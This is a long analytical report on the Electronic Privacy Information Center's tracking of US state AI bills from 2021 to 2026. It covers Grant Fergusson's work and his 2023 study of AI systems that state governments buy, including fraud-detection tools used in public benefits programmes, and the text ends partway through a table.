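# Grant Fergusson and EPIC's tracking of US state AI legislation

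## Who Grant Fergusson is and what EPIC tracks

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a nonprofit research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C. Since 2022, its staff have published lists and assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) bills in US state legislatures. Grant Fergusson is a lawyer who worked there, first as a fellow and later as counsel, mostly on the AI systems that state and local governments buy and use. Other people are credited with the bill lists. Fergusson's main work is a 2023 report on procurement, which is how governments buy goods and services, including software. The report is relevant to EPIC's bill tracking because many state AI bills try to regulate those purchases.

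EPIC was founded in 1994. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), its mission is to secure the right to privacy through advocacy, research and litigation, and it accepts no support from corporations or government agencies. Its money comes from foundations (including Ford and Heising-Simons), private donors, and courts, which sometimes direct part of the proceeds of privacy lawsuits to groups like EPIC. In 2024 it took in about $3.0 million, spent about $3.4 million, and listed 23 staff members. That is a small staff for following fifty legislatures, and AI is only one of EPIC's subjects, along with consumer privacy, government surveillance and online platforms.

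EPIC also advocates for particular laws by drafting model bills, testifying in statehouses and giving legislators technical advice. EPIC (2025) reported that in January 2025 its law fellow Kara Williams briefed a bipartisan group of more than 200 state lawmakers on AI bills then under consideration in Connecticut and Texas. Williams urged them to prohibit algorithmic discrimination (unlawful different treatment of, or effect on, a protected group that results from an automated system) and to close loopholes in their definitions. EPIC is therefore trying to change the bills it lists, which is a reason to check how it chooses them.

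### Why the states

Congress held a year of exploratory hearings on AI and considered several bills, but none became a significant law, Culhane and Izaguirre (2024) reported in *What You Need to Know About State AI Regulations*. One of the most notable, the National AI Commission Act, would only have set up a body of experts. Not much had changed eighteen months later. In *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, an alert to clients of the law firm Jenner & Block, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2025) saw little prospect of Congress advancing a substantive AI bill and described states as stepping in.

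Federal agencies were the other possible source of rules, but Fergusson was among those who thought their position had weakened. *It's Time for Courts to Tackle AI Harms with Product Liability* (Fergusson and Villegas Bravo, 2024) discusses three Supreme Court decisions from that summer. *Loper Bright* ended "Chevron deference", the forty-year-old practice by which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Jarkesy* stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from fining a defendant for securities fraud without a jury trial. *Corner Post* allowed newly injured parties to challenge decades-old agency rules. After these rulings, an agency could still try to regulate AI under its existing powers, but a court was more likely to throw the rule out.

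State legislatures, meanwhile, were introducing too many bills for anyone to read comfortably. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, worked with Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility to analyze 1,804 state and congressional bills on AI and automated decisions from 2023 to mid-April 2025 (ACLU, 2026). Because the total counts bills introduced, it is a much better measure of interest in the subject than of enacted law.

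The federal government has also responded to the states' lead with attempts at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The two main failures in Congress were a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which fell in July 2025, and an effort to put AI provisions into the annual defense bill, which fell that December, according to press reports collected by the Institute for Family Studies (2026). President Trump signed an executive order later that December. According to EPIC's *AI Policy* page, the order directs the Justice Department to lead a task force that will sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify states with "onerous" laws and seek to deny them broadband money. EPIC openly opposes the order, and its summary reflects that. The order instructs federal agencies but doesn't itself repeal any state's statute, and the White House still needs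 Congress or the courts to do that.

### How a state bill becomes law

A member introduces a bill in one chamber, and the leadership sends it to a committee, which can hold hearings, amend the text or take no action. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber votes on it. The second chamber then follows the same steps, and the two must agree on one text before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Nebraska has only one chamber, so its bills go straight from there to the governor. A bill must pass during a legislative session, the period in which the legislature meets and can pass bills, and most bills that haven't passed by the end of the session die. The deadlines can be tight. In California in 2024, according to the IAPP's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Tracker*, kept by an association of privacy professionals, members had until February 16 to introduce bills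 and until May 24 to get them through their own chamber. Final passage had to come by August 31, and the governor had until September 30 to sign or veto.

Bills move through state legislatures at very different speeds, as the dates in Kraczon's (2022) *The State of State AI Policy (2021-22 Legislative Session)* show. An Alabama bill that forbids police to make an arrest based only on a facial recognition match went from introduction to signature in under three months. Vermont's bill on AI in state government began in March 2021 and reached the governor in May 2022. It could take that long because some legislatures let bills carry over into a second year. A California bill on the state's own automated systems passed the Assembly in June 2021. That August it was placed on the Senate's "suspense file", where bills that cost money wait for a decision, and Kraczon still listed it as pending a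 year later.

Across all subjects, an average of under 15% of bills become law, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for business clients. *Overview of US state legislative bills on AI in 2023*, by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, counted 43 bills across 21 states that would regulate how businesses develop or use AI. Four had become law, 21 had failed and 18 were still pending. All four new laws were general consumer privacy laws with some AI provisions.

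The word "passed" can also be misleading. EPIC's *The State of State AI Laws* (2023) lists among laws passed an Arizona bill on ballot processing that the governor vetoed, and a Hawaii resolution that urges Congress to discuss AI's benefits and risks but places no duty on anyone who builds or uses AI. EPIC marks the veto in the table, but counting the rows would still overstate the number of laws. Even a signed law may not take effect for years. Indiana's privacy law passed in May 2023 and took effect in January 2026.

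The bills share several terms. Many concern automated decision-making systems, which are software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, such as whom an employer hires or who receives benefits. These bills usually divide duties between the developer (the company that builds the system) and the deployer (the company or agency that uses it on people). A common duty is an impact assessment, a documented review of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. State privacy laws often add a profiling opt-out, which lets people refuse automated analysis of their personal data for significant decisions. Many other bills target deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, that show something that did not happen.

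Some legislators have tried to address many of these issues at once with a comprehensive AI bill, which sets rules across many sectors instead of for one use or industry. One example is the New York AI Act, which EPIC supported in testimony. It would require companies that use AI in decisions about people's lives to tell those affected beforehand and let them opt out or appeal. Developers and deployers would both have to carry out regular independent audits and report to regulators. The bill also includes a private right of action, which lets harmed individuals sue, whereas many state laws leave enforcement to officials.

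The reach of such a bill depends heavily on which uses of AI trigger it. Speaking for EPIC about a Washington State bill in February 2026, Williams told Inside AI Policy, a trade publication, that it covered only AI that is "a substantial factor in a consequential decision". Williams was referring to decisions on matters such as employment, housing, health care, education and insurance. The bill would not cover software that recommends films. Whether it covered a hiring tool would depend on how much weight the employer gave the tool's output, and the word "substantial" leaves much room for dispute.

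### Fergusson at EPIC

Fergusson joined EPIC as an Equal Justice Works Fellow. Equal Justice Works is a US nonprofit that places lawyers with public-interest organizations to carry out projects, and Fergusson's covered AI and automated decisions in state and local government. Fergusson's earliest post as a fellow is from January 26, 2023. In *Public Benefits, Private Vendors*, Fergusson (2023) observed that private companies had developed most of the systems EPIC had uncovered in public welfare programs, although a few state agencies had built their own. On September 14, EPIC (2023) announced *Outsourced & Automated*, a report on AI tools that states buy from companies such as Deloitte, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. In a summary published that October, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute named Fergusson as the report's author.

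In between, Fergusson contributed to a short series on the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) covers the part on governance. Fergusson wrote it and the next installment with Ben Winters, then EPIC's senior counsel, and is the only named author of the installment on mapping risks.

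Fergusson came closest to a general view of state AI law in the 2024 article on product liability, which he wrote with Maria Villegas Bravo, a colleague at EPIC. They wrote that states were passing piecemeal laws against particular harms, such as election deepfakes, and had so far passed only one general AI law. They proposed a remedy that courts could apply without new legislation. US courts often decide whether a maker is liable for a defective product by weighing the risk of the defect against the cost of preventing it. Fergusson and Villegas Bravo argued that courts should hold AI developers responsible for errors and bias because developers can usually prevent them more cheaply than anyone else, through design changes, better control of training data and audits.

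The argument is reasonable, but the test depends on what the precautions cost, and the article gives no figures for that. Auditing one benefits system and redesigning a large language model are very different expenses, as a developer's lawyers would point out. The article does establish that by mid-2024 Fergusson did not see legislation as the only way forward, or expect it to arrive soon enough for the people already affected.

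Fergusson told Axios in March 2024, "You cannot untrain generative AI," meaning that a company cannot remove personal data from a model once the model has been trained on it. EPIC also lists him on two panels that year, one at Yale on propaganda in elections and one in September on trends in state and federal AI governance.

The later dates are less certain. *AI Legislation Scorecard* (Williams, 2024), a guide to judging AI bills, still listed Fergusson as a fellow in June 2024. EPIC's staff list for that year has him as counsel, so he was probably promoted in the second half of the year. An undated social media profile in his name describes him as formerly at EPIC. EPIC's current policy page, which includes an update from August 2026, names Caitriona Fitzgerald, Calli Schroeder and Williams as its AI policy experts. That list may not include everyone at EPIC, but together with the profile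 it suggests that he left between late 2024 and the summer of 2026. No firmer date is available.

### The lists and their authors

Caroline Kraczon compiled the first session list, dated August 8, 2022, while she was a law clerk at EPIC. VentureBeat reprinted the list in full and also credited her, and by 2024 she was back at EPIC as a law fellow. The Digital Government Hub, an online library on public services, credits the second list, published on August 3, 2023, to Katrina Zhu. Kara Williams wrote EPIC's October 2024 review of California's session, *California Legislative Session Roundup* (Williams, 2024). She also wrote the scorecard, which lists Fergusson as one of five contributors without specifying what he contributed.

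That credit is the closest documented link between Fergusson and EPIC's assessments of bills. No known session review, year-end review or tracker page lists him as an author. He may well have advised the colleagues who wrote them, since his subject was state and local government and the office is small, but that is a guess. Credit for the lists should go to Kraczon, Zhu and Williams.

EPIC tracks bills in two ways. One is a dated list, which Kraczon arranged by whether a bill had passed, failed or was still pending, and which the 2023 review turned into tables by subject. Each list shows where bills stood in early August. California's legislature, the most active example, was still weeks from its deadline on both dates, so some of the most closely watched bills had no outcome yet. The entries also seem to have been compiled by hand, which would explain some errors. For example, Kraczon lists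 a Mississippi education bill as passed in March 2021 but introduced in January 2022.

The other form is the standing policy page, which has changed a good deal. In an earlier version, EPIC linked to the two session lists and explained that it left out state laws mainly about investing in AI or general research because "they do not improve protection of individuals against algorithmic harm". The session lists were less selective. Kraczon included a proposed Hawaii tax credit for investors in AI businesses, and the 2023 tables include a Maryland grant program for companies that adopt new industrial technology.

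The page now has a few paragraphs on deepfakes, chatbots and comprehensive AI bills in place of the links it used to have. Readers cannot filter the page or the lists by state or look up a bill's current status. For California at least, the IAPP is more useful because it sorts bills by year and by whether they became law. Winters, who once led EPIC's AI work, has since moved to the Consumer Federation of America and started a newsletter there on state AI and privacy law. Winters promised an update every two weeks, which is much closer to the pace of the legislatures than one list each August.

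## How EPIC sorted state AI bills from 2021 to 2026

EPIC sorted state AI bills by status in 2022 and by subject in 2023. Its current policy page just describes three broad areas: deepfakes, chatbots and comprehensive bills. Because the headings changed each time, the three overviews give only a rough picture of how state law developed.

### From status to subject

Kraczon listed 23 state measures, of which seven had passed, 12 were pending and four had failed. The list also included four local measures. Baltimore, New York City and Bellingham, Washington, had each passed one, and the fourth was pending in Washington, D.C.

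Several of the seven state laws mainly set up bodies to study or oversee AI. Alabama created an advisory council, Illinois a task force on the future of work, and Vermont a division to review the state's own systems. Alabama and Colorado also restricted facial recognition. Another Illinois law allowed employers to keep relying solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person, but required those that did to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they turned away and of those they hired. Mississippi's law added AI to the school computer science curriculum.

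Sorting bills by status shows which measures are binding, but the labels go out of date. The 2022 list has Missouri and Nevada bills to create technology task forces under "failed," and legislators in both states proposed similar task forces in 2023.

For the 2023 review, EPIC put laws taking effect and laws just passed in their own tables and divided the proposals among nine headings. The tables of proposals have 66 rows:

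| Heading | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer privacy | 10 | New Hampshire bill with a profiling opt-out |
| General harms | 4 | D.C. bill against decisions based on protected traits |
| Employment | 6 | New Jersey bill requiring bias audits of hiring tools |
| Healthcare | 7 | Maine bill protecting nurses' right to overrule AI |
| Insurance | 3 | Rhode Island bill making insurers disclose data sources |
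| Government use | 10 | California inventory of high-risk state systems |
| Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) | 6 | Pennsylvania bill on fake sexual images |
| Transparency and study | 16 | Pennsylvania registry of businesses using AI |
| Other | 4 | Rhode Island ban on AI in sports betting apps |

A single row can cover more than one bill. EPIC put three competing Massachusetts privacy bills in one row, whereas in 2022 Kraczon had given two Massachusetts bills with identical text separate entries.

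Many bills would also fit under more than one heading. California's AB 331 covered decisions in employment, education, housing and healthcare, and EPIC put it under general harms. A New York bill to stop subsidized film companies from replacing actors with AI is under generative AI, although it is at least as much about jobs. A Pennsylvania bill that would let AI determine eligibility for public benefits is under "other", even though a government agency would use it. At least four of the ten bills under government use would mainly create a study body or order a review, so the list has more study bills than the 16 rows suggest. The row counts show roughly where legislators were active but are not reliable totals for any one subject.

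### AI rules inside privacy laws

EPIC's main finding in 2023 was that most new AI rules were part of general consumer privacy laws. Its table of passed measures has 13 rows, including a vetoed Arizona bill and a Hawaii resolution. Six of the other 11 are privacy laws, from Delaware, Indiana, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee and Texas. Among the remaining five, Connecticut set up an AI office and a task force, Texas created an advisory council, Maryland funded grants, Georgia regulated automated eye assessments, and North Dakota clarified that AI is not a person. The finding holds up, although EPIC seems to have miscounted slightly. Its introduction gives ten states with privacy laws that contained AI rules and were passed or taking effect that year, while its tables list eleven. The introduction omits Delaware, which passed its law on June 30 and may have been added late.

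The AI provisions in these laws usually consist of a profiling opt-out and a data protection assessment, which is an impact assessment focused on personal data. For example, a large property company in Montana might use software that scores rental applicants from their spending data and automatically rejects anyone with a low score. An applicant could tell the company not to profile them for that decision. If the scoring posed a "heightened risk of harm", the company would also have to assess and document those risks, whether or not anyone opted out.

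The opt-out covers only certain significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or credit, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *U.S. State Legislative Bills on AI* (2023), and generally only decisions with little or no human involvement. A company that had an employee approve each score might therefore avoid the rule, depending on the state's definition. Applicants also have to know about the scoring before they can refuse it. State laws also differ. Utah's doesn't require assessments, and Iowa's has no profiling opt-out.

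An opt-out also differs from a right to challenge a decision already made. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, found twelve bills in at least eight states that would let people appeal an automated decision to a human reviewer with the power to overturn it. No bill with this kind of appeal had passed when they wrote in early 2026. By then, some right to opt out of or question automated decisions was standard in new privacy bills.

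### What became of Illinois HB 3773

EPIC's 2023 employment table includes Illinois HB 3773, introduced that February. EPIC described it as a bill to restrict employers from using race, or zip code as a proxy for race, in automated hiring decisions. The governor signed it in 2024. Rubenstein (2024) reviewed state bills for Consumer Reports in *An Emergent Focus on Discrimination in Automated Decision Systems* and counted 20 that year on bias in automated decisions. Of those, only HB 3773 and a broader Colorado law had been signed. The Illinois law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker.

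The final law is much broader than the proposal EPIC described. It amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main anti-discrimination statute, and covers all the groups the act protects in employment. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against those groups in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, firing or other terms of employment. A worker doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must notify workers when they use AI for these employment decisions. Unlike New York City's hiring law, the Illinois law doesn't require an annual bias audit.

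EPIC's 2023 entry still describes the proposal, so anyone relying on it today would miss most of the groups and decisions the law covers, as well as the duty to give notice.

### Deepfakes

The only deepfake measure in the 2022 list is California's SB 1216, which proposed a working group. Kraczon described it, apparently in error, as amending a law against false advertising. The enacted text, California Legislature's *SB-1216 Secretary of Government Operations* (2022), mentions the advertising law only as background and adds a separate section to the Government Code.

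The governor signed the bill on September 30, less than eight weeks after Kraczon's list came out. By then legislators had dropped the working group and given its job to the secretary of government operations. The secretary had to study the risks of deepfakes and report by October 2024, but only if the legislature provided the money. That section of the law expired at the start of 2025.

A 2019 California law on election deepfakes banned distributing deceptive audio or video of candidates unless it carried a disclosure, according to the California State Senate's fact sheet *SB 1216 (Gonzalez) Deepfake Working Group*. Kraczon's list started in 2021, so it left out that law.

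In 2023, three of EPIC's six generative AI entries were about synthetic media. Two New York bills would have required disclosure in advertisements and political messages, and a Pennsylvania bill would have made it a crime to spread AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. EPIC's table of passed laws includes no deepfake laws, but *State Legislation Update* (2024), from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), lists election deepfake laws enacted in 2023 in Michigan, Minnesota and Washington. EPIC's August cutoff may explain part of the gap, but its lists still make the later growth look more sudden than it was.

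The growth was still very large. In 2024, Rubenstein counted 111 deepfake bills in 43 states, more than in any other category, and 34 of them were signed. The next year, 67 of the 144 AI laws in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* were about deepfakes. By March 2026, legislators in 38 states had introduced 188 deepfake bills that session, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank.

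EPIC now says that dozens of states have passed deepfake laws, many of which amend existing statutes to cover AI-generated content. That probably helps explain why there are so many, since a state that already bans sharing intimate images without consent can extend the ban to fake ones without setting up a new system of regulation. Most of these laws restrict what people do with AI and place no duties on the companies that build it, so the number of deepfake laws is a poor measure of how strictly states regulate AI companies. One exception is a 2025 Texas law. MultiState reported that it requires AI apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

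### Chatbots and EPIC's model bill

EPIC's page lists five states with chatbot laws. Utah, Illinois and Nevada regulate chatbots used for mental health care. California and New York require safeguards in companion chatbots, which generally imitate a person and keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations. These are only examples, and they give little idea of how many states acted in 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 1. Three of the laws were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. At least eight states also had separate laws on mental health chatbots.

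All twelve companion laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. Each of these states except New York and Rhode Island adds protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content.

The laws differ more in which products they cover. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply broadly to bots that simulate human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Connecticut also prohibits a company from offering minors a companion bot if the company could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This standard is demanding because a companion bot can generate almost any text.

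Both parties have supported laws on companion chatbots. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 14 companion chatbot or similar laws enacted in the first half of the year. Republicans controlled the legislature and governorship in eight of the states that passed them, and Democrats did in six. The parties disagreed mainly over age checks and parental supervision, and Republican-backed bills were more likely to have strong requirements for these.

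EPIC wrote its own proposal, the People-First Chatbot Bill, with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The three groups released it on December 9, 2025, and were already sharing it with lawmakers in several states, according to Privacy Daily's *Advocates Target AI Chatbot Privacy Concerns With ‘People-First’ Model* (2025). The June 2026 version, *People-First Chatbot Bill* by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), covers users of all ages and every kind of chatbot.

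Much of the model bill restricts how companies use data. Companies could not sell chat logs or use them to target advertisements. They would need consent to train models on adults' conversations and could not train on minors' conversations at all. Users would see a notice that they are talking to a chatbot before its first reply, every hour after that, and whenever they ask whether it is a real person. Companies would have to assess the risk of suicide attempts, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and publish information about those assessments at least quarterly. For minors, they would have to disable design features that create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Users could sue over violations of the data rules for $5,000 each or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

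The model bill's liability section goes further than the requirements the companion laws share. A company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. Unlike Fergusson and Villegas Bravo's 2024 proposal, the bill would not let a company argue that further precautions cost too much. Injured users could win more easily, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which could be difficult in a case of suicide or mental illness.

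EPIC (2026) announced that two members of Congress, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, had introduced a federal bill based on the model in July 2026. The bill would require companies to assess these risks every month.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of state AI bills for 2023 vary more than fourfold. BSA, a trade group for business software companies, counted 191. NCSL found at least 115, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found 43. EPIC didn't publish a total.

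Most of the difference seems to come from what each organization counted. Bryan Cave counted only bills that would regulate private businesses. NCSL also included resolutions, studies, spending and bills on government use of AI. BSA's number is close to the figure of just under 200 in MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, which uses a very broad definition that includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items to attract AI investment. A similarly broad definition would explain BSA's total.

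The counts also differ partly because they ended on different dates. Bryan Cave stopped counting on June 22, 2023, with four privacy laws enacted. EPIC's list has the same four plus Oregon's, passed on June 23, and Delaware's, passed on June 30. NCSL's count ran until January 2024. Dates and subject matter don't explain all of the difference, though. NCSL's estimate for private-sector bills alone was 86, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, twice Bryan Cave's number. Some of that gap probably reflects different judgments about what counts as an AI bill.

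Privacy laws are the hardest to classify. Rubenstein left out bills that were mainly about privacy. That rule would remove six of the 11 enacted laws in EPIC's 2023 table, and with them its main finding. Either including or excluding privacy laws is defensible, since the AI clause is a small part of a privacy law but may be the only rule that applies to a company's automated decisions.

Companion bills, copies of the same bill introduced in both chambers, cause a smaller problem. Rubenstein listed only the Senate version. MultiState counts New York's companion bills separately at introduction but combines them once they become law, which makes the share of bills that pass look slightly lower than it is.

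MultiState counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Brennen's center at New York University counted 159 AI laws for 2025, excluding laws on data centers. The startup advocacy group Engine reported in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills that year. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025.

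The full-year total for 2026 will be higher than 109, because California had not yet enacted any AI laws when Brennen counted. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September the governor had signed several bills, on chatbots and independent audits, and had yet to decide on others.

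## Fergusson's study of AI bought by state governments

Ten rows in EPIC's 2023 bill tables concern AI used by governments. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), published six weeks after those tables, examines how agencies get these systems, mostly by buying them from private companies. The report covers 621 contracts across all 50 states, with an estimated value of $720 million. It is good evidence of how states buy AI and what the contracts contain, but the dollar figure is much less reliable.

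### How EPIC gathered the contracts

The project began in 2021 with a narrower study of AI in the District of Columbia's government. EPIC then sent open records requests to agencies in D.C. and 27 states, asking for contracts and supporting documents such as validation studies and privacy assessments. It chose agencies that reportedly already used AI, mainly in criminal justice, employment, health, housing and welfare. Of the 47 agencies Fergusson lists, 21 supplied nothing relevant. EPIC found much of the missing information in public contracting databases, and it also interviewed agency employees and corresponded with legal aid groups.

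Fergusson defines AI broadly, as any system that automates a task, helps people make decisions or makes decisions in their place. This covers chatbots and criminal risk scores, but also software that extracts text from documents. The broad definition makes sense for a study of government decisions, because a simple rule can cut off someone's benefits as easily as a complex model can. But it also means that many of the 621 contracts are for software that few people would call AI today.

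Ten vendors account for more than $715 million of the total. In order of estimated value, they are:

| Vendor | What states buy |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | Screening and management of unemployment claims |
| Optum | Medicaid management, including fraud detection |
| Accenture | Maintenance of Arizona's benefits platform |
| Aisera | Generative AI chatbots and staff assistants |
| Fast Enterprises | Michigan's former unemployment system, MiDAS |
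| Thomson Reuters | Detection of benefits fraud |
| IBM | South Carolina's Medicaid benefits platform |
| LexisNexis | Identity checks, fraud scoring and records searches |
| Northpointe (now Equivant) | Risk scores for criminal defendants |
| Webauthor | Assignment of child protection cases |

Most of these companies sell systems for public benefits, so the report covers welfare and unemployment insurance in much more detail than policing or schools.

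### What the $720 million measures

Fergusson's appendix describes the $720 million as an estimate of what agencies paid. The web page for EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* (2023) calls it a "total possible market reach", which is more accurate. Many contracts had no fixed price, so EPIC assumed that every participating state bought everything on offer at least once.

That assumption matters a lot because of cooperative purchasing, in which one lead state negotiates an agreement that other states can use without running their own bidding process. Utah led many of these agreements through NASPO, the national association of state procurement officials. EPIC entered the same price list once for each state that could use it. Aisera's services, for example, were available to 40 states at a listed $2.37 million each, or about $95 million total. This seems to be why Aisera ranks above Fast Enterprises,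 whose Michigan contract is listed at $88.9 million. The table doesn't show how many of the 40 states bought anything from Aisera.

The contract count has the same problem. Colorado has three rows for one Thomson Reuters product, each through a different reseller. Arizona's $121 million Accenture contract appears twice, although the vendor ranking seems to count it once, since counting it twice would have put Accenture ahead of Deloitte. A Georgia contract for criminal risk assessment also appears twice at the same price, once as a single-source purchase and once as a competitive bid.

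The sample also misses some spending. Fergusson reports that Deloitte made over $410 million from pandemic unemployment contracts in at least eight states, all without competitive bidding. In a later summary, Fergusson put Deloitte's total in the sample at $193 million across 16 contracts. The $720 million therefore doesn't measure what states spent or set an upper limit on it.

### How one fraud detection system works

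The best-documented product in the study is Thomson Reuters' Fraud Detect, formerly FraudCaster. Thomson Reuters acquired it in March 2020 when it bought Pondera Solutions, which built the software. D.C.'s Department of Human Services had a $929,987 contract for it and a related case management tool. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which Fergusson helped write, describes how the system works, drawing largely on D.C.'s records.

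Fraud Detect combines the agency's data on benefit recipients and the shops where they spend their benefits with commercial data, including home addresses, social media profiles and the names of people connected to each recipient. It then looks for patterns and issues alerts. Traveling 25 miles or more to a big-box store or checking the balance on a benefits card 12 or more times a year could trigger an alert. The system also gives households a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the frequency and severity of their alerts and on other patterns. Staff can use these scores to rank households for investigation.

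Both of those triggers have obvious innocent explanations. Someone living on food assistance has good reason to check the balance once a month.

The harm from a false alert depends on what the agency does with it. According to EPIC, California's unemployment agency hired Pondera in December 2020 to review 10 million claims, and Pondera flagged 1.1 million of them. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) found that the agency stopped payments on all the flagged claims without warning the workers. More than 600,000 people with legitimate claims missed weeks of payments before their accounts were unfrozen.

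EPIC wrongly describes this as an accuracy rate of 46%. The figure is at best the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, and it assumes that everyone who failed to unfreeze an account had committed fraud. Some may have given up. The figure also leaves out the 8.9 million claims that Pondera didn't flag, so it doesn't measure how often the system was right overall. A tool that is wrong about half the people it flags could still help investigators decide whom to check first, but it is a bad basis for stopping payments before anyone has checked.

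The records also lack the information an agency would need to judge the tool. D.C. told EPIC that it had no documents on accuracy testing and no information on how the contract had affected recipients. Illinois withheld several documents as "proprietary and confidential". EPIC (2024) wrote that under most of the contracts, Thomson Reuters keeps control of the source code, the proprietary data and the system's operation. But Fergusson praises a clause that gives Illinois ownership of the data and other work produced under its contract.

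### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dated January 3, 2024, EPIC argued that Thomson Reuters had engaged in an unfair and deceptive practice by selling a poorly tested system for decisions about benefits. EPIC also alleged violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights over data that companies compile for decisions about credit, jobs and some benefits. Thomson Reuters stated on its website that customers may not use Fraud Detect as a factor in deciding eligibility for government benefits, but marketed it to benefits agencies on the same page. EPIC asked the FTC to investigate the company, halt the practices and seek deletion of the model.

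EPIC's claim about Fraud Detect's reach became stronger as others repeated it. In the 2023 report, Fergusson wrote that the product was "available to" 42 states. The complaint says Thomson Reuters provides it to agencies in at least 42 states, and StateScoop's *Nonprofit behind FTC complaint about automated fraud-detection software* says 42 state governments use it. The contract table supports only the claim that it was available to them. The complaint names Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Nevada and D.C. as places where the company runs the system for agencies.

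The outcome is unclear. In a later post, *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven Deceptive and Fraudulent AI Systems*, EPIC mentions only that it had "encouraged" the FTC to investigate a fraud detection system. EPIC also joined the National Health Law Program and the nonprofit Upturn in a complaint about Deloitte's benefits eligibility system in Texas, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024).

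### Does buying software hand over public decisions?

Fergusson argues that when state agencies buy AI software, they often let vendors make policy without public input. The public may have a chance to comment on a decision an agency makes itself, or have a hearing or a written record to challenge. The procurement process mainly tests price, competition and financial risk, even though the software may contain choices that work like public rules, such as how far a person can travel for groceries before the trip looks suspicious. Trade secret law can then keep those choices hidden.

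Michigan's MiDAS system is Fergusson's strongest example. It flagged applicants for fraud if they left a field blank, and it miscalculated their incomes. People who disputed a finding received a questionnaire with answers already filled in, which got them flagged again. MiDAS falsely accused more than 40,000 people. The contract let the state audit the vendor's data security, but that audit would not have tested whether the accusations were true.

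Outsourcing was only part of the problem, though, because officials in California and Michigan chose to act on the flags. A state can also hire a company without giving up control. Arizona developed its benefits platform itself, and its contract requires Accenture to maintain the system and support staff training. Fergusson presents this contract as a model, even though it is one of the largest in the $720 million total. The terms of a contract seem to matter more than whether a private company is involved.

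The report also understates the case for automation. Agencies had too few staff to handle the surge in pandemic claims, and StateScoop put the eventual theft from relief programs at hundreds of billions of dollars. California's unemployment director, Nancy Farias, said it would be a mistake to stop the state's fraud prevention measures and that people were underestimating identity theft, according to AP's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny*. The Legislative Analyst's Office had urged lawmakers to reject new money for such tools because they made it harder for legitimate claimants to get paid.

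Pondera told D.C. that its product would be a "force multiplier" for an agency with limited resources. Jon Coss, Pondera's former chief executive, has defended keeping the workings of such systems secret so that fraudsters can't evade them. That is a fair reason not to publish the exact triggers, but it doesn't explain why D.C. had no accuracy tests. Neither StateScoop's interview with Fergusson nor its news story, *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint*, includes a response from Thomson Reuters.

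### What Fergusson recommends

Fergusson wants agencies to audit AI systems before and after they buy them. Vendors would disclose a system's capabilities and limits when they bid, and the contract would require regular testing for errors and bias. Some uses, such as emotion recognition, would be banned. An agency that can't afford proper oversight would leave decisions to people.

Many of Fergusson's other recommendations concern contract terms. Fergusson would restrict what vendors do with government data, require them to report on how their systems work, and have trained staff review important decisions. Contracts would also either expire or let the agency take over the system. A maximum price would help the public see what a system costs. Iowa's fraud detection contract capped the initial work at $45,000, whereas D.C.'s housing authority paid a tenant screening company for each report.

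People affected by a decision would receive notice and a chance to appeal or opt out. Fergusson also supports a private right of action, and cites California's AB 331, which never became law, as a sign that states were experimenting with one. A contract could instead name the people affected as beneficiaries with their own rights, so they could seek a remedy without new legislation. This is one of the report's more useful ideas, although vendors would probably resist it or charge more.

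### Which government-use bills passed

The bills on EPIC's lists would do much less than this in some states and nearly as much in others. A study commission gathers information and makes recommendations, but it can't stop a purchase. An inventory shows the public which systems agencies have. Binding purchasing rules set conditions an agency must meet before it buys or uses a system.

| Measure | What it does or would have done | Outcome |
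|---|---|---|
| Vermont H 410 | Creates a division and an advisory council to review state AI, and requires an inventory | Became law in 2022 |
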